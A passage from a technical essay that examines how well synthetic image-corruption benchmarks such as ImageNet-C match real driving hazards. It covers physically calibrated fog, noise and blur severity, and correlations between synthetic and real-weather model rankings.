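Simulating mirrors and glass takes more than geometry. A wet road can have almost the same shape as a dry one but reflect light differently. Geometry also doesn't show what is outside the frame or how a lamp changes from moment to moment. Three-dimensional corruptions seem to make familiar hazards more realistic and add a few new ones, but they still miss many of the hazards at the object locations.

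Most photographs, however, come without measured depth, so another model has to estimate it, and its estimates may be wrong for exactly the surfaces that cause trouble. If it treats a puddle's reflection as a hole in the road, the added fog will be wrong there too.

### Corruptions that overlap or lack a clear cause

Some hazards have no matching corruption, while others have several. Becker and colleagues classify each kind of image damage by its main cause and its main visible effect. They list four causes: the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, and faults in data transfer or the wider system. They combine these causes with the visible effects to form twelve groups.

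ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions fall into eight of the groups. Ten of them are in three groups, with four kinds of blur, three of noise and three of weather. The other five groups have one corruption each. The four groups with none are colour and white balance, obstruction of the view, system faults and temporal damage.

This affects the scores because the mCE weights every corruption equally. Suppose a model has a corruption error of 80 on all fifteen, and a new training method halves its error on the three noise corruptions. Its mCE falls from 80 to 72. If each of the eight groups counted equally, noise would count once instead of three times, and the average would fall only to 75.

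It is less clear whether the three kinds of noise are redundant. Becker and colleagues measured how much each corruption alters a picture using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that is zero for identical images. Gaussian and impulse noise scored almost the same, at 0.329 and 0.309 on the lowest level and 0.664 and 0.662 on the highest. But models may still fail differently on corruptions of equal strength. Shen and colleagues found that people reacted similarly to several kinds of noise, while models did not. A more direct test of redundancy would be to train a model on one corruption and see whether its errors on another also fall.

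Corruptions that look alike can also have different causes. Poor focus depends on distance and the lens, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure. Smoothing by a camera's software depends on none of these. Becker and colleagues argue that a detector that works on images with one artificial blur may therefore still fail on another. This is a good reason to keep several blurs in the suite, but not to let them dominate the average.

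The contrast corruption can correspond to many different hazards. The catalogue's causes of low contrast include a large light source (61), a thick medium (183), a lens that blocks some colours (947) and poor focus (1019). If a model does badly under this corruption, an engineer can't tell from the result whether to look for fog, diffuse light or a bad lens.

Elastic transformation is the hardest to justify as a hazard. It stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture. A misshapen lens might do something similar, and so might hot air over a road, which bends light and makes objects appear out of place (entry 189), but neither closely matches the program. The severity levels are also out of order. On Becker and colleagues' photographs, the LPIPS values for levels 1 to 5 were 0.424, 0.511, 0.207, 0.332 and 0.404, so level 2 altered the pictures most and level 3 least.

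Elastic transformation causes a further problem in object detection, because the usual programs move the object without moving the box that marks the correct answer. A detector can find the object in its new position and still lose points. For a driving system, it would be reasonable to leave elastic transformation out of the average.

The taxonomy of Becker and colleagues helps find such imbalances, but it cannot replace a hazard catalogue. It organises kinds of corruption that researchers have already programmed, and none of its twelve groups is meant for mirror images, glass doors or misleading shadows. The researchers also acknowledge that their placements are partly a matter of convention. For example, they put brightness under image processing, whereas the table above puts it under light sources. Both placements fit because the program only makes pixels lighter.

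### Does it matter that entries are missing?

A defender of ImageNet-C could reply that covering a list has no value in itself, and that a hazard's importance depends on whether it occurs and whether it causes errors. The catalogue includes electronics that emit light instead of receiving it (entry 1130) and a system with no camera (entry 771). Adding these to a test suite would cover more of the list without making the suite better at finding failures.

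This is correct, and it rules out the share of rows covered as a measure of quality. A better measure of a hazard's importance would be

added error = share of images with the hazard × (error with it − error without it)

If a low sun appears in 1% of images and raises the error on them by 30 percentage points, it adds 0.3 points to the average error. Mild blur that appears in 20% of images and raises the error on them by 2 points adds slightly more, 0.4 points. The low sun may still matter more for safety, because its errors are concentrated in a few images where the system may fail almost completely.

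Nobody has these figures for the whole catalogue. The stereo study that Zendel reprints gives only part of the answer. Its experts had to mark each hazard at least once in each dataset where it appeared but did not try to mark every occurrence, so the study can't show how common each hazard is or how much harm it does on its own.

Even so, this partial evidence goes against the defender. Most of the hazards that the experts found were everyday ones, and of these the fifteen corruptions imitate only overexposure. They have nothing for dark scenes, hidden objects or surfaces with little texture. (Lack of texture matters more for stereo than for segmentation, so the gap may be smaller for other tasks.)

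The WildDash results point to the same conclusion. The two hazards that stood out for both networks were unusual road coverage and windscreen interference, and ImageNet-C has no good match for either.

There is much less evidence about the hazards that are hardest to simulate. Mirror images and transparent objects plausibly cause errors, and the catalogue explains how, but neither the stereo study nor WildDash reports a separate figure for them. It would make sense to simulate underexposure first, since it is common on roads at night and needs only a short program. A few dozen labelled photographs of reflections in wet roads would show whether models detect them as people, before anyone builds a simulator to produce thousands more.

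## What severity levels correspond to in the physical world

A corruption can match a hazard in kind but not in strength. If a model fails in level 3 fog, an engineer needs to know whether a car using it should slow down when visibility drops to 500 metres or to 50. ImageNet-C doesn't give a visibility distance for each level, because its levels are program settings without physical units.

Becker and colleagues point out that "severity" means different things in different fields. In corruption suites, it refers to whatever parameter a program happens to have. Image quality researchers choose their levels by what viewers notice or find objectionable. Researchers who model fog and haze physically express severity as distance, density or visibility, scales that an engineer could use on a road.

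### What the five levels set

The software library YAMLE contains a lightly adapted copy of ImageNet-C's published code. The table lists some of its settings for full-size pictures.

| Corruption | What the number sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Average photon count of a white pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
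| Impulse noise | Share of values turned black or white | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | Radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fog | Amount of haze | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Contrast | Share of contrast kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The steps between severity levels follow no common rule. Gaussian noise grows by about half at each step, while the blur radius grows by one pixel at the first step and by two at each later one. Fog has the same amount of haze at levels 3 and 4, which differ only in how rough the clouds look.

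Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions either. Fog and the contrast corruption both reduce the difference in brightness between neighbouring parts of an image, so both can be measured by how much of that difference they keep. At level 1, both keep 40%. At level 3, fog keeps 29% and the contrast corruption keeps 20%. At level 5, fog keeps 25% and the contrast corruption keeps 5%.

The strength of a severity level also depends on image size. The code uses weaker settings for tiny images like those in CIFAR-10. At level 5, their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is less than level 2 on full-size images, and their fog has as much haze as level 1 on full-size images.

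The mCE adds up the errors at all five severity levels before dividing by AlexNet's errors, so the division doesn't put the individual levels on a common scale.

The choice of severity levels can affect comparisons between models even when they all face the same pictures, because the levels determine how much each strength counts in the average and models don't all decline at the same rate. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of models that find camouflaged objects, PFNet and ZoomNet dropped sharply between levels 3 and 4 of the blur corruptions. If a suite had four levels beyond that point instead of two, both models would have a much lower average without having changed. Similarly, *SwordBench* found that the image model CLIP visibly degraded from level 3 of Gaussian noise but only from level 4 of shot noise.

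### How real fog fades a scene

Fog has a standard physical unit, visibility, and a fairly simple formula connects it to the picture. Droplets scatter some of an object's light before it reaches the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the camera. The brightness that the camera records is

I = J·t + L(1 − t)

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog, and t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that gets through. In evenly thick fog, each metre removes the same proportion of the remaining light. Over a distance of d metres, the transmission is therefore

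t = exp(−βd)

The attenuation coefficient β describes how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which t has dropped to 5%. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives

V = ln 20 / β ≈ 3/β

so a β of 0.01 per metre means a visibility of about 300 metres.

Suppose a dark car with a brightness of 0.3 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.5, in fog with a brightness of 0.9. If β is 0.01 and the car is 20 metres away, t is exp(−0.2) = 0.82. The car's brightness becomes 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.41, and the wall's becomes 0.57, so the car is still easy to see. At 200 metres, t is exp(−2) = 0.135, and the car's brightness of 0.82 is almost the same as the wall's 0.85.

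Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this formula to create Foggy Cityscapes. They used Cityscapes' stereo pictures to estimate the distance at each pixel. These estimates had many errors and large holes, which they repaired by dividing each picture into small patches and treating each as a flat surface. They then made versions of the dataset with five values of β from 0.005 to 0.06, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres.

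### Fog without distance

ImageNet-C's fog program, which has no information about distance, generates a random cloud pattern p, with values between 0 and 1, adds c times that pattern to the picture and scales the result back down. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, the new brightness of a pixel x is

x′ = (x + c·p) / (1 + c)

Writing t for 1/(1 + c) turns this into

x′ = x·t + p(1 − t)

This is the physical formula with two changes. The transmission t is the same across the whole image, so the fog hides the same fraction of the scene everywhere. The random pattern p replaces the fog's brightness, so the brightness varies from place to place.

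At level 1, c is 1.5 and t is 0.4. Where p is 0.5, the dark car's brightness becomes 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the wall's becomes 0.50, whether they are 20 or 200 metres away. The table shows how much of the contrast between the car and the wall remains under each kind of fog.

| Fog | Car at 20 m | Car at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes, 600 m visibility | 90% | 37% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 300 m | 82% | 14% |
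| Foggy Cityscapes, 150 m | 67% | 2% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 100 m | 55% | 0.2% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 50 m | 30% | 0% |
| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 40% | 40% |
| ImageNet-C, levels 3 and 4 | 29% | 29% |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 | 25% | 25% |

One can also convert a level into the visibility that would fade an object at distance d by the same amount:

V ≈ 3d / ln(1 + c)

Level 1 of ImageNet-C's fog corresponds to a visibility of about 65 metres for a car 20 metres away and about 650 metres for a car 200 metres away. A street scene contains objects at both distances, so no single visibility fits the whole image. Compared with real fog, ImageNet-C's fog obscures nearby objects too much and distant ones too little, which may be one reason why scores in synthetic fog correlate only weakly with scores in real fog.

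*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) made a similar conversion for a whole set of images, based on how much contrast each picture kept. The median visibilities for levels 1 to 5 were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. Even the mildest level is therefore dense fog for a typical picture, much thicker than the 600-metre fog of Foggy Cityscapes. Visibility also varied widely between images at the same level, with the 90th percentile six to eight times the 10th. The equivalent visibility fell steadily from level 1 to level 5 in only 52% of the images.

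The result also depends on how one measures contrast. When the study compared the overall spread of brightness in each picture, the equivalent visibilities for levels 1 to 5 were 128, 114, 123, 141 and 152 metres. Level 5 is the clearest by that measure because the patchy clouds add their own variation in brightness.

The study then tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points across the five ImageNet-C fog levels, but by 55.4 points across physically modelled fog that increased in severity until the models were guessing. Anyone who tested these models only with ImageNet-C's fog would probably conclude that fog hardly affects them.

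Older segmentation networks are more sensitive. Kamann and Rother found that PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 78.8 to an average of 34.4 across the five levels of ImageNet-C's fog. Whether the levels cover a useful range therefore depends on the model and the task.

The physical fog formula assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere and evenly lit by daylight, so it doesn't suit a night scene with headlights. It also can't remove the sharp shadows in a sunny photograph, which make the added fog look unreal. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes in which their program had correctly located the sky, leaving 550 of the 3,475 Cityscapes pictures with detailed labels.

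*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* also tests whether handling distance carefully makes synthetic fog better for training. A network trained without synthetic fog had an mIoU of 34.9 on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real foggy pictures. Training on synthetic fog raised this to 36.2 when holes in the distance estimates were filled with the nearest value, and to 37.8 with the paper's full method.

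This is modest evidence that better physics helps. The full method also did best under a second training schedule, but all versions scored below 34.9 with that schedule. Changing the schedule made a difference of 3.4 points, about twice as much as changing the fog.

### Rain, noise and blur

Weather services measure rain in millimetres per hour, and Halder, Tremblay and colleagues use the same unit to set the strength of the rain they render onto driving images. How rain looks in an image also depends on the camera's exposure time. A drop falling at 7 metres per second moves 17.5 centimetres during an exposure of 1/40 of a second and leaves a long streak, but it moves only 7 millimetres during an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second. Cameras usually need longer exposures at night, so the same shower can look very different by day and by night.

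The amount of rain in a picture is also hard to measure. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests models that search for people in aerial images, checks the strength of its corruptions with image statistics. Eight of its nine corruptions pass the check directly, but rain has no usable statistic. Measuring sharp edges doesn't work, because rain streaks add edges while the haze that comes with rain softens them.

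Sensor noise depends mainly on how much light reaches each pixel. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N. The electronics add read noise, which is present even in complete darkness. With r for the read noise, expressed as a number of photons, the ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

With r at 5, a pixel that collects 1,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 31, and one that collects 10 has a ratio of 1.7. Raising the camera's gain (the ISO setting) brightens a dark picture but amplifies the noise along with the signal. A physical noise scale must therefore specify both the light level and the gain.

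ImageNet-C's shot noise comes close to having a physical scale, since its setting is a photon count. But at level 5, a white pixel collects only three photons. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), which tests models that count people in crowds, simulates low light with far more photons. Its harshest level uses a photon setting of 400 and a fifth of the normal exposure. If the setting refers to a white pixel, that pixel collects 80 photons, more than in ImageNet-C's mildest shot noise.

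The photon counts in ImageNet-C are not quite physical either, because the program applies them to finished pictures, whose brightness has been converted and is no longer proportional to light. As a result, a bright pixel (0.9) gets three times as much noise as a dark one (0.1). Kamann and Rother add their camera-like noise before this conversion, so dark areas come out noisier, as in real photographs.

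Gaussian noise is even harder to translate into physical terms, and two recent benchmarks do it differently. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests driving models that combine images, language and control, treats a standard deviation of 10 on the usual 0 to 255 scale as typical read noise, and 70 as severe amplification in low light. *CrowdCC* also describes its Gaussian noise as read noise, but its three levels are only 2.6, 6.4 and 12.8 on the same scale, so its strongest noise is only slightly above what *Lost in Fog* treats as typical. ImageNet-C's levels range from 20 to 97. An engineer could find the right values for a particular camera by covering the lens, taking pictures at each gain setting and measuring how much the pixel values vary.

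Blur needs a camera's dimensions as well. Take a camera with a focal length of 6 millimetres, an aperture 3 millimetres wide and pixels 3 micrometres across. If its lens sits a distance δ too close to the sensor or too far from it, a distant point of light spreads into a disc with a diameter of

b = δ × aperture / focal length = δ/2

ImageNet-C's level 1 defocus blur is a disc 7 pixels wide, or 21 micrometres on this sensor, which corresponds to a lens 0.042 millimetres out of place. At level 5, the disc is 21 pixels wide and the lens is 0.126 millimetres out of place. The levels can therefore be expressed as lens displacements, which a camera manufacturer can measure, although the numbers would be different for another camera.

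The physical equivalent of a severity level also depends on image size. A disc 7 pixels wide spans 3% of the width of a 224-pixel picture but only 0.3% of a Cityscapes picture, which is 2,048 pixels wide. *AegisBench* accounts for this by defining its blur lengths per 1,000 pixels of the longer side.

Motion blur depends on the camera's movement and exposure time. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 1/40 of a second, the view rotates by half a degree. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, distant objects smear across about 9 pixels. With an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, they smear across less than half a pixel.

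Real lenses rarely blur a point of light into an even disc. OpticsBench uses aberrations such as astigmatism and coma, which can stretch the point into a line or a comet shape. Under Kamann and Rother's realistic lens blur, most networks lost only about two points of mIoU, but errors increased mainly for distant objects. Some networks missed people entirely or mistook them for riders, errors that a small change in the average could easily hide.

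### Attempts at calibration in 2026

*CrowdCC* makes one of the more careful attempts to tie levels to real conditions. Hasan and Peng apply 23 corruptions at three strengths (light, moderate and high) to 2,432 pictures from four datasets, and test 26 models. They define some corruptions by settings an engineer would recognise, such as exposure or a video encoder's quality setting, and scale others to the crowd. The strongest camera shake, for example, smears the picture over a quarter of the typical distance between heads, because the same blur does more harm where heads are small and close together.

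Synthetic rain and snow were calibrated against real photographs. The statistics chosen to distinguish bad weather from clear conditions were contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. At every severity level, the synthetic images' values had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values in the real photographs.

This check can catch rain that is far too grey or snow that is far too bright, but it is quite loose. Suppose the contrast of real rainy pictures ranges from 0.15 to 0.30 between those percentiles. Synthetic levels with contrasts of 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27 would all pass, although they hardly differ and all resemble the mildest rain. A picture with badly drawn streaks could also pass if its contrast and saturation were right. Hasan and Peng acknowledge that they checked only selected aspects of appearance and that their rankings of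 models may not carry over to real weather.

They also make clear that severity levels are not comparable across corruptions, which limits what one can conclude from their ranking of corruptions by harm. Blurring the distant part of the scene ranked as the most harmful, increasing counting error by 99% on average, and shadows ranked as the least harmful, at 11.5%. But the blur's effect ranged from 18% at the light level to 182% at the high one, so it would have ranked much lower with weaker settings.

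A severity parameter taken from a physical formula may not be in physical units. *CrowdCC* uses the fog formula with β values of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.55. If these were per metre, visibility would be between 17 and 5 metres, so the distances must be on some other scale. *Lost in Fog* gives visibilities of about 500 metres for a coefficient of 0.3 and about 100 metres for 0.7. In the standard formula, visibility is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so if 0.3 means 500 metres, 0.7 should mean about 214 metres. Unless the coefficient enters the calculation in some other way, at least one of the labels is wrong.

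Other tests from the same year don't use a physical scale. *RESBev* (2026), which tests models that map a car's surroundings as seen from above, darkens pictures by multiplying their brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3 at its three severity levels. Levels 2 and 3 are therefore almost the same, while level 1 is much brighter.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 corruptions at five levels to ten short clips from a camera in a car, producing 600 corrupted clips. Each level has a severity value without units, from 0.08 for level 1 to 0.75 for level 5. Every clip also has a "sensor health" score between 0 and 1, meant to express how badly the corruption affects it.

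Aher reports that this score falls steadily with severity for all 12 corruptions and takes this as confirmation that the scale is sound. But the score is calculated only from the severity value and a weight for each corruption, so it would fall in the same way even if a bug left the images unchanged.

The more informative test used a baseline model that estimated the health score from the pictures alone. The table shows some of its results. A correlation near 1 means the model's estimates closely followed the official score.

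| Corruption | Correlation | Estimate at level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.77 | 0.353 | 0.208 | 0.059 |
| Motion blur | 0.73 | 0.229 | 0.135 | 0.041 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Snow | 0.29 | 0.372 | 0.354 | 0.259 |
| Defocus blur | 0.12 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.333 |
| Sensor noise | −0.16 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.457 |

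The model's scores barely tracked the severity of defocus blur or compression, and it rated clips with moderate noise as healthier than those with mild noise. It also gave level 1 fog a slightly worse score than level 5 underexposure. A carmaker therefore couldn't rely on this model to warn of a failing camera.

The study did not test whether any model still found cars or pedestrians in the clips, so the result doesn't show that noise and blur are harmless. It also doesn't show whether the severity levels are at fault, because the baseline may be weak. The baseline gave two undamaged night clips lower scores than many corrupted ones. Each correlation is based on 50 clips from only ten scenes, so the negative correlation for noise could be due to chance. Video compression may also have removed some of the added noise when the clips were saved.

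The night clips were already noisy because Aher recorded them at a high gain (ISO 1600), so adding the same synthetic noise to a day clip and a night clip gives different total amounts of noise. A severity value that describes only the added noise leaves out the noise already in the recording.

### Ratings by eye in WildDash

The hazard catalogues don't define severity in physical units either. The guideword "more" prompts an analyst to consider more particles in the air than expected, without specifying a number. WildDash's severity ratings are made by eye, so a "high" rating for particles could mean a visibility of 50 metres or 150. A manufacturer that measured the performance loss precisely would still not know at what visibility the car should slow down.

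The ratings do have an advantage over program settings, because they describe the image the model receives. If a short exposure makes heavy rain almost invisible, a rater will mark the rain as "low", which is probably correct for the vision system. But that rating would understate the effect on braking, since the road is just as wet.

Real photographs don't come with physical measurements unless somebody records them. Foggy Driving consists of 51 pictures taken with a phone in Zurich and 50 from the web, without any distances, so nobody knows the visibility in them. Many methods exist for estimating visibility from a car's camera, and these could supply rough values for older pictures. For new recordings, it would be better to log visibility, exposure and gain when taking the picture.

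### What a calibrated scale needs

A calibrated scale starts with a quantity that can be measured independently of the image, such as visibility in metres, rainfall in millimetres per hour or photons per pixel. The human-tolerated ranges of Hu and colleagues don't provide such a quantity, because they measure visual change regardless of its cause.

The synthetic picture must change in the same way as a real one at the same measured value. A fog chamber would be a good place to check this. Sakaridis and colleagues mention a small one, built to test how drivers react, that could hold fog at a stable visibility. Researchers could photograph a scene there in clear air and at several visibilities, add synthetic fog to the clear picture, and compare it with the real foggy pictures at different distances.

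The comparison should include the errors of several models as well as the appearance of the pictures, because a single statistic would not be enough. At level 3, the smoke and dust corruptions in *AegisBench* leave almost the same contrast in the picture (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet a standard detector found 39% of the people under one and only 6% under the other. *AegisBench* doesn't link its levels to specific real events, because nobody fitted them to measurements from real incidents.

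Testers need to know how often each severity level occurs where the system will operate. Suppose a model's error is 10% in fog with visibility above 300 metres, 20% between 100 and 300 metres, and 60% below 100 metres. A benchmark that weights the three ranges equally gives an average error of 30%. If 80% of the foggy hours on a route fall in the mildest range, 17% in the middle one and 3% in the densest, the average error in fog is 13%. On a mountain road where the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 28%.

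## Whether corruption scores rank models as real conditions do

A severity scale without physical units could still rank models correctly. A carmaker choosing between two networks doesn't need to know how far a driver could see in level 3 fog, as long as the network that does better in that simulated fog also does better in real fog. To check this, researchers needed a group of models, a corruption suite and labelled pictures of real bad weather, and the pictures were the hardest to get.

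### Segmentation models on ACDC

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) supplied such pictures in *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 driving images, with about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. They recorded each condition separately with a GoPro camera and kept only the footage where it was intense. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average. Annotators also used the video and a picture of the same place in good weather to label things that fog or darkness had hidden. A model therefore loses points for missing objects that nobody could identify from the single picture. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so networks trained on Cityscapes can be tested on it directly. One such network reached an mIoU of only 38.0.

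Agnihotri and colleagues used ACDC to test whether corruptions reliably stand in for real conditions. Their Cityscapes models cover 26 combinations of design and backbone, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), some of them tested at two crop sizes. They ran each model on the fifteen standard corruptions and then on ACDC. They set the corruptions to level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

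The table shows their correlations. The last two columns are additional calculations. The 95% range assumes that the 26 models are independent. The share of pairs is how often the artificial test would put two randomly chosen models in the right order if the scores followed a bell curve.

| Artificial test | Real test | Pearson r | 95% range | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
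| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The ranges understate the uncertainty because several of the models are closely related, but the average over all corruptions clearly gives some information about how models perform in real conditions. Models' worst results among the fifteen corruptions correlated slightly better with their ACDC results than their averages did. Other accuracy measures gave similar correlations, between 0.69 and 0.86.

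Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. They also acknowledge that the fog and brightness corruptions match their real counterparts poorly. With 26 models, neither corruption's correlation with its real counterpart is clearly different from zero.

The weak result for brightness is easy to explain, because night makes pictures darker, not lighter. It is harder to explain why artificial frost predicts performance in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog does. The researchers suggest that the frost corruption affects the models much as real fog does, and artificial fog has the drawback of ignoring distance. Another possibility is that some models are better than others at segmenting streets, and this shows on any test that is hard enough, whether or not the test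 resembles the weather.

### Would the clean scores do as well?

Imagine five models with the following scores.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Real fog | Corrupted, above or below expectation | Real fog, above or below expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 28 | +2 | −2 |
| B | 65 | 44 | 39 | −1 | +4 |
| C | 70 | 48 | 40 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 75 | 54 | 41 | −1 | −4 |
| E | 80 | 62 | 52 | +2 | +2 |

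The corrupted scores rank all five models in the same order as the real-fog scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.90, but the clean scores give that order too. On average, a model scores 20 points lower on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, and 30 points lower in real fog. The last two columns show how far each model's drops differ from these averages. The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so a model whose score drops less than average on corrupted pictures is no more likely to drop less than average in fog.

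Clean accuracy is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both scores and makes them agree. Partial correlation removes its influence. With x for the corrupted score, y for the real score and z for the clean score:

r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

In the example, clean scores correlate at 0.973 with corrupted scores and at 0.928 with scores under real conditions. These two correlations multiply to 0.90, which is also the correlation between corrupted and real scores, so the partial correlation controlling for clean scores is zero.

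A buyer who only wants the best of these five models could still use the corrupted scores, since they rank the models correctly, but the clean scores would also identify the best model without a corruption suite. The suite is useful for ranking only if it adds information that the clean scores lack, and this matters most when a buyer must choose between models with almost the same clean score.

Agnihotri and colleagues do not report a correlation that controls for clean scores. How much of their 0.759 correlation would remain depends on how closely clean scores correlate with corruption scores and with real-condition scores. If both of those correlations were 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.53. If both were 0.8, it would fall to 0.33, and at 0.87 it would be close to zero.

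The related benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares clean performance with the worst result under corruption for segmentation models on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. Its text reports "some correlation" between the two, while its summary table describes the correlation as strong. There are exceptions, such as DeepLabV3, which does not appear to be robust to corruptions. The corrupted scores therefore contain some information that the clean scores lack, but nobody has shown that this information is about real weather. Checking this would require only each model's clean, corrupted and ACDC scores, and the group has published its evaluations.

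A partial correlation near zero would not prove that corruptions are useless, because a better backbone may improve clean accuracy and robustness together. Controlling for clean accuracy would then also remove some of the genuine differences in robustness. The test is strict, but it is fair for the claim that corrupted images provide information that clean ones don't.

### The same dispute in image classification

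Image classification researchers had this argument five years earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The conditions included corruptions and natural distribution shifts, which arise from collecting unmodified pictures in a different way. One such shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

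Like relative mCE, their main measure takes into account how accurate a model is on the standard test pictures. To calculate it, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β through the scores of 78 ordinary models. It gives the accuracy on the new pictures that one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

ρ = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

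On ImageNetV2, the ordinary models lie almost exactly on the curve, so their standard accuracy nearly determines their accuracy on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues also calculated effective robustness for the average of the image corruptions. Among models outside the ordinary group, the correlation between this value and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

Training ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix cuts its error on corrupted images by about 17 points, but raises its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points.

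This is strong evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but only weak evidence about driving in bad weather. ImageNetV2 was not designed to include fog or snow. The other natural shifts in the study include household objects in unusual positions and neighbouring frames of a video, which also have little to do with weather.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the conclusion with new test sets. One of them, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of them. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduce this to 53.2%. Clean accuracy cannot explain the gain, because the error on ordinary pictures of the same classes hardly changes (from 7.9% to 8.0%). In a later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also found that the combination helped on ImageNet-R,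 with an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

The paper's closest test to a real camera fault uses 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. It reports that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs tracks performance on these photographs. But none of the training methods helped much when a test on pictures of shopfronts moved from North America to France, and error rates roughly doubled.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Methods that make models robust to corruptions also seem to help when texture and fine detail change, but they seem to do little when the objects look different. Rain and fog probably change mostly texture and fine detail. Testing in another country also changes how the objects look, which a corruption suite built from German street scenes can't include.

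The choice of corruptions also matters. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps, meaning how much training a network on one also makes it robust to the other. This gave them six categories, including blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions. Across 21 models, results for two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were from the same category and 0.10 if they were from different ones.

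They then built thousands of random suites and compared each with five natural test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. Suites of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural sets when drawn from two categories, and 0.716 when drawn from all six. Correlations were slightly higher for larger suites and lower for suites dominated by one or two categories. The best arrangement, with three corruptions from each category, reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

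This supports the complaint that ImageNet-C has too many kinds of noise and blur, but the improvement is small and not universal. ImageNet-C correlated more strongly with ImageNetV2 than the balanced suites did (0.857 against 0.785).

That figure of 0.857 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same test set, probably mainly because the two studies score models differently. Laugros and colleagues measure how many points each model loses from its clean accuracy. More accurate models may also lose fewer points, so subtracting the clean score doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Their models also range from the small ResNet-18 to a large network trained on extra data. Effective robustness is a stricter control because it compares each model with others of the same clean accuracy.

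### Video models that change places

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. One part adds artificial damage to ordinary videos, including simulated rain, snow, night and fog in driving scenes. The other has 572 driving videos filmed in real rain, snow, night and fog (plus a few from other conditions), with three questions for each.

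Some of the 23 open-weight models tested under both artificial and real conditions ranked differently in the two. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat the similarly large Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial conditions but lost to it under all four real ones.

| Condition | Gemma 4, artificial | Cosmos-Reason2, artificial | Gemma 4, real | Cosmos-Reason2, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
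| Snow | 68.8 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Night | 74.7 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 73.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 87.3 |

InternVL3.5, with 38 billion parameters, also outperformed Cosmos-Reason2 under every artificial condition but did worse under every real one. Among smaller models, MiniCPM-V 4.5 showed the same pattern against the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2. Differences this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

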